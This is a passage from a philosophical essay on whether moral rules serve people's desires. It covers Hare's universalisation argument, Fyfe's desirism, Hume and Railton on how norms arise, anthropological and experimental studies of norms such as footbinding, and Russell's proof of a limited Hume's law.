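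That premise is plausible about suffering. A man who really grasps what an operation without anaesthetic would be like for the patient will surely want very strongly not to go through it himself. If he doesn't mind the prospect, he has probably not understood the pain. The premise is less plausible about other preferences. A man may know that if he became addicted to heroin he would crave it with a strength of 9, yet now prefer that nobody give him any in that situation. He may want to be refused because he imagines the craving so vividly.

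Hare would reply that this man is not thinking of the addict as himself. Hare held that the word "I" does more than pick out a person, since thinking of someone as myself already involves caring whether he gets what he wants. On this view, the third premise is true, but only for those who identify with the other person in this way. A driver could know every fact about the cyclist and decline to identify with him without making a mistake of fact or logic.

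The hardest case for Hare was the fanatic. His earlier book *Freedom and Reason* (1963) discusses a Nazi who wants to kill all Jews and sincerely says that he should be killed too if he turns out to be Jewish. The Nazi's principle is universal, and Hare conceded there that no argument could defeat him. In *Moral Thinking*, Hare thought he had a better answer. Suppose the Nazi's devotion to his ideal has a strength of 50, and each of 100 victims wants to live with a strength of 30. If the Nazi fully imagines being each victim, he acquires preferences against the killing with a total strength of 3,000. He can persist only if his ideal is stronger than all of them together. If it were, utilitarianism would agree with him, but Hare thought nobody's ideals are that strong in the real world.

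The Nazi will object to the figure of 50. He doesn't think that the strength of his desire makes the killing right, and he would refuse to weigh his conviction against his victims' wishes. Decent people would object to having their own convictions treated this way. The woman at the station doesn't think that the rule against stealing has a strength of 12 and would stop binding her if opposing desires reached 13. Hare could answer that, on his theory, moral convictions *are* universal preferences, so giving them extra weight because someone calls them moral would beg the question. But anyone who thinks that valuing something is more than a kind of desire will reject that theory, and the argument gives them no independent reason to accept it.

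Hare also admitted that people can escape his argument by making no moral judgements. An amoralist who never says anyone "ought" to do anything isn't contradicting himself. Hare thought most people have good practical reasons not to live like this, but these are reasons of self-interest, like those Mawson attributes to Mill.

Another problem is that although one fanatic cannot outweigh 100 victims, 100 fanatics with a strength of 50 each would total 5,000 and could outweigh them. Hare responded by distinguishing the critical thinking that weighs preferences from the simple principles that people should live by. RyanCarey's *Desire Utilitarianism* (2008), a forum discussion, quotes a later essay in which Hare imagines a wise educator who wants to satisfy everyone's preferences, weight for weight. This educator would discourage sadistic desires because satisfying them gets in the way of satisfying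 preferences as a whole. She would teach people to think of such desires as evil, and Hare added in brackets that they are evil.

### Desirism

Fyfe builds his theory around the educator's question. *A Basic Review of Desirism* (2011) defines a malleable desire as one that praise, condemnation, reward and punishment can change. It calls such a desire good to the degree that it tends to fulfil other desires, and bad to the degree that it tends to thwart them, and it defines a right act as one that a person with good desires would perform. In this theory, to fulfil a desire is to make its object true, whether or not anyone feels satisfied. If a mother wants her children to be healthy, their health fulfils her desire even if she never hears about it.

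Fyfe builds the theory up from a simple case in *Desirism Book Part 0017 Introducing Bett* (2016). A man called Alph has only one desire, to gather stones. Stones are scarce, so he has to spend half his time scattering them before he can gather them again. Then a second person, Bett, arrives with no desires, and Alph has two syringes. One would make Bett want to gather stones, and so compete with Alph. The other would make Bett want to scatter them, which would let Alph gather all day. Alph doesn't care about Bett, but he has a reason to give Bett the second injection. Fyfe concludes that people can have reason to set up a cooperative system without any sympathy or sense of fairness.

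In *Desirism Book Part 0021 Proto Morality* (2016), Fyfe replaces the syringes with praise and condemnation and gives both men an aversion to their own pain. Neither cares about the other's pain, but each now has a reason to make the other averse to causing pain. He can do this by condemning the other whenever the other causes it. Fyfe says the same would hold with 100 Alphs and 100 Betts. If we visited them, we would probably translate what they say as "It is wrong to cause pain to others."

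Suppose that each of these 200 people has a daily chance to save some work by doing something that hurts somebody else, and that each of them gets hurt once a day if everyone takes the chance. With invented strengths, we can compare the community with and without the aversion to causing pain:

| | Nobody minds causing pain | Everyone is averse to causing pain |
|---|---|---|
| Desire to gather or scatter stones, per person | +2 | 0 |
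| Aversion to one's own pain, per person | −10 | 0 |
| Balance per person | −8 | 0 |
| Balance for 200 people | −1,600 | 0 |

The table leaves out the aversion to causing pain because Fyfe defines a good desire by its effect on *other* desires. Those score 1,600 higher when everyone has the aversion, so it counts as a good desire.

Every person in this community also gains 8 from the change, so the total and the individuals' own reasons agree, but they don't have to. Suppose that only the Alphs can save work, and that only the Betts get hurt, though never badly enough to stop them from scattering stones. Without the aversion, the Alphs gain 2 each and the Betts lose 10 each, for a total of −800. The aversion is still a good desire by Fyfe's definition, but every Alph would lose 2 by it and gain nothing. Fyfe's review equates how far a desire tends to fulfil other desires with how far "people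 generally" have reason to promote it. In this community the Betts have strong reasons to promote the aversion, but the Alphs have none until the Betts find a way to make their condemnation hurt the Alphs.

Mill's gap remains even in the equal community. An Alph's own desires give him a reason to make the other 199 people averse to causing pain, but no reason to acquire the aversion himself, since he would do better still if he were the one exception.

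Fyfe's statements suggest he would accept much of this. In the comments on *Right Actions and Modifying Desires* (2009), he denies that fulfilling desires has value in itself. If a woman wants her children to be healthy, their health has value for her, and that is the basic fact. So there is no overall total that everyone has reason to increase. In *Desirism and Objective Moral Facts* (2012), he argues that whether people generally have strong reasons to promote a desire is an objective fact, just as the earth's distance from the sun is. But he postpones the question "Why should I be moral?"

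A commenter named Eli objected that nothing in this is normative. Fyfe replied that every "should" depends on what somebody wants. According to *Prescriptions* (2010), another critic complained that Fyfe had simply redefined "ought" to mean that other people have reasons to encourage certain desires. On that definition, it can be true that Tom ought to care about Rosa even if he has no reason to, because the reasons belong to Rosa and her friends. That may explain why people condemn selfishness, but it doesn't give Tom a reason to care about Rosa.

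The syringes raise a further worry. Bett is perfectly happy scattering stones because Alph chose his desires for him. The village that teaches girls that land is no concern of theirs shapes their desires in much the same way, and the resulting desires fit together just as well. Fyfe points out that Alph isn't sacrificing Bett's interests to his own, since Bett does nothing he doesn't want to do. Most of the women who have learned not to want land also do nothing they don't want to do.

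### Is the definition circular?

Desirism judges a desire by its effects on other desires, but some of those other desires may be bad. Fyfe (2016), in *Definition*, says we need to evaluate them in the same way, by their effects on still other desires, including the one we began with. He considers this circle harmless. Words also depend on one another for their meanings, and some philosophers think beliefs justify one another by fitting together. In his reply to Eli, he called the circle a feedback loop.

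Circles of this kind can be harmless, but they don't always give a single answer. A critic in *Preference Satisfaction versus Desire Fulfilment*, another forum discussion, noticed that the definition might make a desire both good and bad, or neither. Suppose some people in a town want quiet Sundays and others want full churches on Sundays, and these desires help each other. Some shoppers want to buy things on Sundays and some shopkeepers want to sell them, and these desires also help each other. Each pair thwarts the other. We can satisfy the definition by calling the first pair good and the second bad, because the second thwarts good desires. We can also satisfy it by calling the second pair good and the first bad, for the same reason.

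Philosophers who think that beliefs support one another face a similar objection, because a fairy tale can be as coherent as a history book. They often reply that experience must also play a part. Fyfe could say something similar about desires that praise and blame cannot change, such as the aversion to pain. These desires could count without being evaluated, and the rest would have to be consistent with them. This would help with cruelty, but it would not settle the argument about Sundays.

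The alternative is to count all other desires, good or bad. Then there is no circle, but cruel desires count too.

### A thousand sadists and one child

Critics of utilitarianism often imagine 1,000 sadists who would enjoy the torture of one child. If the right act is the one that fulfils the most and strongest desires, enough sadists will make the torture right. Fyfe agrees that this refutes theories that evaluate acts directly, but he thinks desirism avoids the objection because it evaluates the sadists' desire first.

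In *Right Actions and Modifying Desires* he explains this with an imaginary knob that controls how many people have a desire and how strongly. His example is the desire to rape. Turning the knob up means more desires have to go unfulfilled, either those of the rapists or those of their victims. At zero, nobody has to suffer or go without something he wants, so people have strong reasons to turn it down. The review applies the same reasoning to the sadists and adds that their number makes no difference, because more sadists only means more thwarted desires.

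The critic in the forum discussion was not persuaded. If all other desires count, then one sadist's desire to torture the child helps to fulfil the same desire in 999 other people. Suppose that each sadist's desire has a strength of 1 and the child's aversion has a strength of 600. The verdict then depends on what we evaluate:

| What we evaluate | Desires fulfilled | Desires thwarted | Verdict |
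|---|---|---|---|
| The act of torture | 1,000 | 600 | Right |
| One sadist's desire, given the other 999 | 999 | 600 | Good |
| The desire to torture, in everyone who has it | 0 | 600 | Bad |

Fyfe needs the last row. A reader who commented on *A Desire to Thwart the Desires of a Minority* (2016) suggested making this explicit by asking what would happen if everyone had the desire. Fyfe also has good reason to think in these terms, because praise and condemnation usually affect kinds of desires throughout a community, and in his small world a general aversion is easier to create than a narrow one.

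But the last row is only as clear as the boundaries between desires. The same critic imagined one person who wants to torture the child, another who wants to test the torture chamber, and a third who is kind and wants the sadists to be happy. The three desires are different, and each helps to fulfil the other two.

The method can also count the victims' desires as bad. Suppose that most people in a country want nobody to practise a certain minority religion. Evaluated across everyone who has it, the desire to practise that religion thwarts the desires of the majority and perhaps fulfils nobody else's. So that desire is bad, and so is the majority's desire to stop the practice. Removing either desire would end the conflict. A reader called Kmeson raised a similar problem with Fyfe, pointing out that when two people's desires thwart each other, the victim's desires may be the worse ones.

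In *A Desire to Thwart the Desires of a Minority*, Fyfe says that members of the minority and anyone who befriends them have reason to condemn the majority's desire. His best answer, though, is that people can harm each other in so many ways that nearly everyone has strong reasons to promote a general aversion to thwarting others, which would protect the minority too. This argument is plausible where people mix and anyone might end up outnumbered on some question. It is weaker where the minority is small, permanent and powerless, because the majority can then teach its children to be kind to each other and cruel to outsiders at little risk to itself.

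Other critics have asked why desires should come first. The philosopher Richard Chappell, who used to hold Fyfe's view, wrote in *Open Thread* (2008) that it was "somewhat arbitrary" to make every evaluation depend on desires. RyanCarey asked whether someone should fulfil more desires when he can do so without changing anybody's. If he should, desirism seems to be ordinary utilitarianism with some advice about education, and if he shouldn't, something other than the fulfilment of desires must explain why.

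In *Kmeson's 2nd Question Exotic Choices* (2008), a reply to Kmeson, Fyfe considers a doctor who could save five patients by killing a healthy one. He argues that to approve of this, people would have to weaken their aversion to killing, and many would then kill because they had wrongly convinced themselves that it was for the best. We are safer among neighbours who would refuse even when killing really would save more lives. Fyfe thinks this also explains our reactions to the sadists. People acquire their desires in the real world, where an aversion to hurting children is extremely useful, and they can't switch it off when a philosopher describes an unusual case.

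This explains well why the case horrifies us, but it doesn't settle whether the torture would be wrong in a world where the sadists really did have more to gain than the child had to lose, which is what the critic wanted to know. When Fyfe considers people who are always kind to each other but want to thwart a minority, he says that they are not human and might as well live on Proxima Centauri. He would want to know far more about them before deciding what they should do. He adds that people on Earth would still have reason to side with the minority, because we have reason to promote an aversion to cruelty among ourselves, even if the majority there has no reason to stop. On his theory, both we and the victims could object, but the majority would not be overlooking any reason of its own.

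## Do the moral values that societies hold serve what their members want?

Fyfe argues that people have reasons to promote desires that help others get what they want. Whether real societies have acted on those reasons is a factual question. Circumstances and desires change, so a moral code that once suited people will not keep suiting them by luck alone. Anyone who thinks that moral values continue to serve people's desires therefore needs to identify a mechanism that keeps the two aligned. David Hume described one in the eighteenth century, and Peter Railton described another in 1986.

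### Rules that pay the people who keep them

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argued that the rule against stealing grew out of self-interest, without anybody inventing it for the public good. Goods are scarce and easy to carry off, and people notice that they do better by leaving each other's things alone, as long as everyone else does the same. Hume compared them to two men who row a boat in time without having promised each other anything. The rule gains strength slowly, as people find out how inconvenient it is to break it. They come to approve of it morally because they sympathise with everyone whom theft would harm.

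Hume thought that each person gains from the general practice of respecting property, compared with a world where nobody's property is safe, even though a single honest act can do harm, as when a poor man repays a miser. He also thought that the rule against stealing would lose its point if nature supplied everything in abundance. On his account, then, the rule depends on what people want, since it would disappear if they no longer needed it to get those things.

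But many different rules about property could be better for everyone than having none. In the hungry village, the family that owns the grain benefits greatly when its neighbours don't steal, while the neighbours get little in return because they own almost nothing the family could take. The neighbours may still prefer the rule to a fight over the barn, and that is enough to sustain Hume's convention even if most of the village gets very little of what it wants.

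Hume himself drew a harsher consequence in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. He imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak to resist us or to make us feel their resentment. He thought we should treat them gently, but that rules of justice would not apply to them. If moral rules arise only as Hume's conventions do, they will suit people who can make trouble for one another, and anyone else will have to rely on kindness.

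### Unrest as a corrective

In *Moral Realism*, Railton extended his idea of a fully informed adviser from individuals to whole societies. On his theory, a social arrangement is morally right if approving of it would be rational for someone who knew all the relevant facts and counted everyone's interests equally.

Railton also thought that people could move towards this standard without knowing the theory. He first gave the example of an individual, a traveller called Lonnie, who doesn't know that dehydration is making him feel ill. Lonnie craves milk, which would be hard for him to digest. If he happens to drink something clear and feels better, he may start to want clear drinks, and his desires will have moved closer to what is good for him.

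Discontent gives a society feedback, as Lonnie's stomach did for him. When an arrangement neglects a group's interests, people in that group become dissatisfied and may work less willingly, protest or rebel. This gives everyone else a reason to take their interests into account. Railton therefore expected norms to cover more people over time and to depend more on how actions affect human interests. He did not think that progress was inevitable, and he recognised that repression and ideology could keep discontent from having any effect.

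This is a plausible account of why some norms change, but it is less convincing as a reason to expect norms to approach the standard of equal interests, because some people can cause much more disruption than others. Dockers who stop work disrupt a city within a day, while young children and prisoners can be treated just as badly and have no comparable way to press their claims. The powerful also do not have to respond with concessions. If the grain-owning family would lose 20 units a year by letting the hungry households farm some of the land, but only 5 by hiring guards, it will probably hire guards.

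People may feel no discontent if they have adapted their preferences to what they can get, like the women who grew up thinking that land was no concern of theirs. Even when Railton's mechanism works, it can be very slow. Revolts by enslaved people helped to end slavery in some places, but only after it had lasted for thousands of years.

### What 60 societies praise

Many researchers now think that the function of morality is to promote cooperation. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested a version of this view across 60 societies. They used game theory to define cooperation as interaction from which everyone involved can gain. They identified seven kinds of behaviour that solve recurring problems of cooperation, and predicted that people in every society would consider all seven morally good.

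Their evidence came from an archive of ethnographies, which are anthropologists' descriptions of particular peoples. The 60 societies came from six regions. For each society, the archive had at least 1,200 pages of material, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year. Searches for passages about ethics, norms and the seven behaviours produced 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources.

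Two of the authors read every paragraph and noted whether it presented any of the behaviours as morally good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, then judged the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant. The readers' first judgements agreed only moderately, and they discussed their differences until they agreed. They had sometimes disagreed about whether a paragraph expressed approval or no moral judgement, but no reader had seen approval where another saw disapproval.

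| Behaviour | Paragraphs that present it as good | Societies, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | 214 | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 44 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 151 | 43 |
| Being brave | 101 | 32 |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 35 |
| Dividing a disputed resource | 17 | 9 |
| Respecting property | 218 | 54 |

Only one of the 962 judgements was negative. An ethnographer reported that the Chuuk, a Pacific island people, admire open theft because it shows that the thief fears no one. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk describe respect for property favourably. Gaps in the archive may partly explain the low numbers in the last column, because the authors found more of the seven values in societies that had more paragraphs in the archive.

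This is good evidence that people almost everywhere praise these kinds of behaviour. It is weaker evidence about morality as a whole, because Curry and colleagues looked only for attitudes to cooperation. In a comment published with the paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom objected that they would also have to show that people don't make moral judgements about other things. People everywhere have moral views about sex, for example, and he found it implausible that those outraged by a man who has sex with a pig are upset that he is a bad cooperator. Curry and colleagues accept that nobody has yet shown whether their theory can explain chastity and some ideas of purity.

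They recorded what people praised, but not what people wanted or whether praising a behaviour helped anyone to get it. Their instructions let a mere mention of "property rights" count as approval of respecting property. The hungry village and the village of small farmers would therefore get the same score on property, although the rule serves few people in the first and most people in the second.

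The theory also counts some very unequal bargains as cooperation, such as giving way to a stronger rival, because both sides avoid a damaging fight. Suppose two men want the same field, and each would lose 5 in a fight. If the weaker man gives way, the stronger man gains 10 and the weaker man gains nothing, and both prefer this to fighting. If they share the field, each gains 6. Sharing has the higher total, 12 against 10, and the weaker man would much prefer it.

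The archive contains praise for respecting superiors in 35 societies and for dividing a disputed resource in only 9. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because the second count excludes general praise for sharing. The counts also depend on whom the ethnographers talked to, since chiefs and elders are likely to speak well of respect for superiors.

The theory also predicts that societies will rank the seven values differently, depending on which kinds of cooperation benefit them most. This prediction is closer to the idea that values track desires. The authors had the impression that some societies put family before the wider group and others did the reverse, but they could not test the prediction because they had recorded only whether each value was present. Even if a test confirmed it, we would not know whose benefit determined the ranking.

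### Rules that punishment keeps in place

A rule can also survive because people punish anyone who breaks it. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modeled this mathematically in their 1992 paper *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. In the model, some people are "moralists", who keep the rule, punish people who break it, and also punish people who fail to punish. Once moralists are common, they do better than people who break the rule or let others break it, even if the rule benefits no one. This holds as long as being punished is worse for a person than either obeying the rule or punishing others.

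A later model by Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, shows why the benefit drops out. If we leave aside occasional mistakes, keeping a rule pays when

group size × share who punish × harm done by each punisher > cost of keeping the rule

A rule's benefit to the group does not affect whether a person gains by breaking it, because the rule-breaker shares in that benefit as much as everyone else. Suppose that a village of 100 people forbids whistling. Each villager would get 5 units of pleasure from whistling, but 90% of the village would shun a whistler, who would lose 1 unit for each person shunning them. A whistler would gain 5 units and lose 90, so nobody whistles. The village loses 500 units of pleasure and gets nothing in return. If nobody punished whistlers, the rule would soon collapse.

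Shunning whistlers takes effort, so the villagers also need a reason to do it. In the 1992 model, they do it because others punish anyone who doesn't. Then somebody must punish those who fail to punish the non-punishers, and so on. Henrich and Boyd doubted that people really do this and wrote that the endless series "seems like a mathematical trick". *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, which defends a different explanation of cooperation, also calls the punishment of non-punishers a questionable assumption about real people.

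Henrich and Boyd therefore replaced the endless series with a tendency to copy the majority. When nearly everyone obeys, there is hardly ever anyone to punish, so being willing to punish costs very little. People who copied only the most successful villagers would gradually stop punishing, because those who don't bother do slightly better. But a weak tendency to do what most people do is enough to prevent this. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tendency needs a strength of only about

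rate of mistakes × (cost of punishing ÷ cost of being punished)

If people break the rule by mistake 1% of the time, and punishing harms the punisher half as much as it harms the person punished, this comes to 0.005. Without punishment, the tendency would have to be stronger than 0.5 to keep people obeying a rule that leaves them worse off. In a society with a tendency that strong, no new practice could spread, however useful.

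So the argument that useless rules can survive does not require an endless series of punishers, but it does require people who will punish others even when doing so leaves them worse off. There is good evidence that such people exist. *Punishment*, a review of research on the subject, reports that players in laboratory games pay to punish others even when nobody is watching and they will never meet the same person again.

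These models show that a harmful rule can last, but not how many actual rules are harmful. If punishment can support any rule, it is puzzling that so many societies have rules that help people cooperate. *Culture, evolution and the puzzle of human cooperation* (Henrich and Henrich, 2006) attributes this to competition between groups. Some groups happen to settle on rules that make them richer, more numerous or better at war, and their rules spread and displace those of other groups.

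One of their examples is the Nuer and the Dinka, two neighbouring peoples in southern Sudan. They lived in similar country with the same technology, but the Nuer kinship system could unite far more people over a much larger area. For about a century from 1820, the Nuer expanded into Dinka land. They drove off or killed many Dinka and absorbed others, who took up Nuer customs.

Competition of this kind favours rules that help a group expand, which do not always give its members what they want. Henrich and Henrich mention sexual norms that lead to more births. A rule that made girls marry at 14 might spread this way even if almost every girl hated it. Rules can also spread when people imitate a neighbouring group because it is healthier or better housed, and rules that spread like this are more likely to give people what they want.

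Competition between groups also works slowly. In *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) think that for most of human history institutions changed too slowly for individuals to notice. They point out that peoples with the same environment and technology often have different institutions. Some of these institutions may serve people equally well, but a rule that suits nobody could evidently last for many generations before a better one replaced it.

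### When nobody wants to go first

For about a thousand years, many Chinese families bound their daughters' feet so tightly that the girls were crippled for life. The political scientist Gerry Mackie (not the philosopher J. L. Mackie) argued in a 1996 paper that most families would have preferred to stop, but none could do so alone. Men would not marry women with natural feet, so a family that spared its daughter would probably have ruined her chances of marriage.

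Some invented numbers show how this can trap everyone. Suppose that a family values its daughter's marriage at 10 and her healthy feet at 4:

| | Other families bind | Other families don't bind |
|---|---|---|
| This family binds | 10 | 10 |
| This family doesn't bind | 4 | 14 |

If the other families bind, this family does better by binding too, yet every family would gain 4 if they all stopped together. The custom can continue without punishment, and people may come to think of it as a matter of decency.

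Mackie's best evidence is how the custom ended. In Dingxian, a rural area south of Beijing, families bound the feet of about 99% of girls in 1889, 94% in 1899 and none in 1919. Reformers had set up societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. These promises solved the problem in the table because they guaranteed that girls with natural feet would find husbands. If families had valued bound feet for their own sake, the promises should have made much less difference.

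Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates, who collected the memories of elderly women in rural China, offer another explanation. They argue that foot-binding kept young girls sitting still at spinning and other handwork, and that it declined when factory cloth made this work less valuable. If they are right, the custom did follow what parents wanted, and it changed when their circumstances did. But it did not serve the girls, who had no say and had to live with the results.

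People can also keep up a norm because they misjudge one another. The economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott tested this in Saudi Arabia, where by custom a husband had the final say on whether his wife took a job. In a study published in 2020, they brought together 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in groups from the same neighbourhoods. Each man said privately whether he agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many others in his session had agreed. The researchers rewarded accurate guesses.

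In all, 87% of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work, but about three-quarters of them underestimated how many others did. The researchers then chose half of the men at random and told them the true figure for their group. Finally, every man chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matched women with jobs:

| | Men not told | Men told |
|---|---|---|
| Signed their wives up for the service | 23% | 32% |
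| Wife had applied for a job outside the home 3–5 months later | 6% | 16% |
| Wife had interviewed for one | 1% | 6% |

Because the researchers chose at random who learned the figure, it is reasonable to conclude that learning it caused the differences. The share of wives who actually had jobs outside the home rose only slightly, and chance could explain the rise. In a second experiment, the researchers offered women temporary work. Women who learned the level of support among men were more likely to choose a better-paid job outside the home over one they could do from home.

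The men's private views may have been less liberal than they told the researchers. But if most of them had just given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, learning the other men's answers should not have changed what they did for their wives months later.

Someone who thinks that values serve desires could reply that these men did not hold the value themselves. They only thought that their neighbours did, and their own values fitted what they wanted quite well. This is a fair point about private values, but the neighbours' apparent disapproval still kept wives at home, and a social norm affects people through what others seem to think. An investigator should therefore ask people both what they value and what they believe their neighbours value, because either answer alone could be badly misleading.

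### Do moral codes survive because they spread or because they help?

John Wentworth's post *Human Values ≠ Goodness* also started a dispute about how much of inherited morality helps people get what they want. Wentworth used "values" to mean what appeals to people when they imagine it, and he argued that the morality people teach one another fits those values only loosely, because moral messages can spread for many reasons. "Don't steal" helps create trust and makes it easier for everyone to get what they want. But people who are easily disgusted press rules about cleanliness on people who are not, rules about obeying elders are convenient for parents and teachers, and other rules spread for political reasons.

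Wentworth argued that people should check moral rules before discarding them, and gave the example of Albert, who discards them all and does whatever appeals to him at the moment. Depending on which rules he ignores, Albert ends up broke, ill, in prison or without friends who trust him. Wentworth thought people have to follow much of conventional morality to satisfy their own values in the long run.

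One commenter replied that Wentworth had missed that much of morality exists to get people to cooperate when they would gain by cheating, and so helps *others* to get what they want. Albert always ends up worse off in Wentworth's examples, and the commenter asked about an Albert who breaks a rule, gains by it and leaves somebody else worse off.

Wentworth answered that most people don't enjoy taking advantage of others, and that he would try to stop those who do. The commenter thought that whether people enjoy it depends heavily on their upbringing. Most past societies considered wars of conquest glorious, and many kept slaves. He suggested that people today feel as much sympathy as they do largely because generations of moral teaching have encouraged it, and that this sympathy might not last without that teaching.

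His examples also count against his own view, since the societies that glorified conquest praised it publicly. Wentworth similarly argued that moral teaching in general has promoted different things at different times and for different reasons, so he saw no more reason to trust it to support cooperation than to trust people's feelings. The commenter replied that, in his own experience, his sense of what is good often follows what would benefit other people, while his private feelings mostly follow what would benefit him. He also asked what would stop people from cheating if everyone ignored moral teaching. Police and money might help, but he thought morality had been quite useful for this.

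Experiments give each side some support. Richerson and colleagues report that many people cooperate with strangers even in anonymous games played only once, as one would expect if Wentworth is right about how most people feel. But when people play repeatedly and can contribute to a common fund, some don't contribute, which leads others to stop, and contributions fall towards zero. If players can punish those who don't contribute, cooperation holds up. Good feeling was apparently not enough to sustain contributions, as the commenter would predict. However, all these players grew up with some moral code, so the experiments cannot show how people would behave without one.

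The two explanations are compatible, because helping a group to cooperate is one way for its rules to spread. The models of punishment suggest that each side is partly right. Pressure from others can sustain cooperation that would collapse if everyone followed their private feelings, but it can also sustain a ban on something harmless, such as whistling. The two sides disagree about how many inherited rules are of each kind, and neither offered a count. The survey of 60 societies cannot supply one, because it covered only rules about cooperation.

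Wentworth's test for rules can also keep a rule that nearly everyone would be better off without, or drop one that others depend on. He asks readers to pay attention to other people's values, but his main reason for keeping a rule is that breaking it would be bad for the person who breaks it. A Chinese family in 1880 that applied this test would have gone on binding its daughter's feet. A man who could evade his taxes without getting caught or feeling guilty would have no reason to pay them.

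To find out whether a rule serves people in general, we have to ask what would happen if everyone gave it up together. The rule against stealing probably passes this test in the village of small farmers, and footbinding fails it. But one family cannot test a rule by breaking it alone. The Chinese reformers had to persuade many families to give up footbinding at the same time.

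## Can a moral conclusion be proved from facts about what people want?

Suppose we know for certain that a village's rule against stealing satisfies everyone's desires better than any alternative would. Does it follow that the villagers ought to obey it? In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume complained that writers on morality passed over this kind of question. They began with "is" and "is not" statements about God or human affairs, then suddenly used "ought" or "ought not" in every sentence. Hume thought the change was easy to miss but very important, and he wanted these writers to explain how the new relation could follow from others that are "entirely different from it".

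Philosophers usually take this passage as the logical claim that purely descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion. Premises entail a conclusion if the argument from them to it is valid. Philosophers call this claim Hume's law, and in this simple form it is false.

### Two counterexamples

Arthur Prior, a logician from New Zealand, accepted the law in *Logic and the Basis of Ethics* (1949), but in 1960 he found a way to refute it. Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, gives a short version of his argument, which begins like this:

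1. Many people in England drink tea.
2. Therefore, either many people in England drink tea or every New Zealander ought to be shot.

This is valid, because an "either–or" sentence is true whenever one of its halves is. If line 2 is normative, then a descriptive premise has entailed a normative conclusion, and Hume's law is false. If line 2 is descriptive, we can use it as a premise in a second argument:

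1. It is not the case that many people in England drink tea.
2. Either many people in England drink tea or every New Zealander ought to be shot.
3. Therefore, every New Zealander ought to be shot.

This argument is also valid, and now both premises are descriptive and the conclusion is plainly normative. So the law is false either way. The second argument has a false premise, but the law is still false because it is about validity. Some logicians reject the form of inference that the second argument uses, but *A Farewell to Fragility* (Humberstone, 2024) describes a variant of the dilemma that doesn't use it.

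If we restricted Hume's law to sentences that are purely descriptive or purely normative, we would exclude line 2 as "mixed", but we would also exclude exactly the kind of premise that Hume wanted writers to explain. An example is "If the family has more grain than it can eat, it ought to share." This is logically equivalent to "Either the family does not have more grain than it can eat, or it ought to share", so it is mixed in the same way as line 2. An earlier theorem by Restall and Russell (2010), in *Barriers to Consequence*, had the same defect of ignoring mixed sentences.

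George Mavrodes published a different counterexample in 1964. Many philosophers think that "ought" implies "can", meaning that if a village ought to feed everyone this winter, then it can. If they are right, the fact that the village doesn't have enough grain to feed everyone proves a moral conclusion, that it has no duty to do so.

Denying that somebody has a duty may not itself be a normative claim, but the same principle also leads to claims about what someone may do, which seem as normative as any other. If a night watchman cannot stay awake for a week, then it is not true that he ought to, which means he may fall asleep.

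### A law with an exception

In *How to Prove Hume’s Law* (2022), the philosopher Gillian Russell defends a limited version of the law. Her proof uses models, which are small invented universes that determine which sentences are true. Each model contains some possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. One is the actual world, and at least one is "superb", meaning that everything in it is as it ought to be. "People ought to keep their promises" is true in a model if people keep their promises in every superb world. "People may break their promises" is true if people break their promises in at least one superb world.

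Russell counts a sentence as normative if, in some model where it is true, changing only which worlds are superb could make it false. "Many people in England drink tea" is not normative, because its truth depends only on what happens in the actual world. A sentence can also contain the word "ought" without being normative. "Either people ought to pay their debts or it is not the case that they ought to" is true in every model, so changing which worlds are superb could never make it false.

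The theorem is that descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion, unless every change of the superb worlds, in every model where the premises are true, leaves the conclusion true. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the exception does not apply. Then in some model the premises are true, and changing the superb worlds gives a second model in which the conclusion is false.
2. The premises are descriptive, so they are still true in the second model.
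3. The second model therefore has true premises and a false conclusion, which means that the argument is not valid.

Prior's first argument falls under the exception. Its conclusion is normative by Russell's definition, but as long as the English drink tea, the conclusion is true no matter which worlds are superb. The premises of Prior's second argument are not purely descriptive, because changing which worlds are superb can make the "either–or" sentence false. Mavrodes's argument also falls under the exception. If the village feeds everyone in no possible world, no choice of superb worlds can give it a duty to do so.

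The exception applies to every valid argument from descriptive premises to a normative conclusion, because if the premises stay true when the norms change, so must anything they entail. So nobody could find a counterexample to the theorem. The theorem is still useful, because it shows how little such arguments can achieve. Given the facts in the premises, their conclusions hold under any norms. For example, the fact that the village cannot feed everyone cancels the duty under every moral code, so it doesn't help anyone choose between codes.

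### From desires to "ought"

The investigator wants to choose between codes, and her argument has one premise:

1. The rule against stealing satisfies everyone's desires better than any alternative.
2. Therefore, people ought to follow the rule against stealing.

We can test it with a model that has just two possible worlds:

| | World 1 (the actual world) | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule satisfy everyone's desires best? | Yes | Yes |
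| Do people follow the rule? | Yes | No |
| Superb in the first model? | Yes | No |
| Superb in the second model? | No | Yes |

The conclusion that people ought to follow the rule is true in the first model, where they follow it in the only superb world, and false in the second, where they steal in the only superb world. The premise is true in both models because what people want in World 1 is the same in both. The premise therefore does not entail the conclusion, and the exception does not apply.

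More facts of the same kind would not help. The investigator could add that everyone wants to follow the rule, that they would still want to if they were fully informed, and that they all believe they ought to follow it. These facts about people's minds can be true in both models. The argument would become valid only if the investigator added that people cannot help following the rule, because that would rule out World 2. But then the conclusion would follow from people's inability to steal, not from their desires.

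Her premise must also be descriptive. Choosing whose desires to count, and how to weigh them, can require a moral judgement. If "satisfies everyone's desires best" means that the rule gives each desire the weight it deserves, a change of norms can make the premise false. The theorem then does not apply, but she has relied on a normative premise from the start.

Russell's models allow any group of possible worlds to be superb, as long as the group contains at least one world. World 2 can therefore be superb, even though the people in it rob one another and get less of what they want. It is reasonable to judge that such a world could not be superb, but that is a moral judgement and doesn't follow from logic.

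### Does the theorem take sides?

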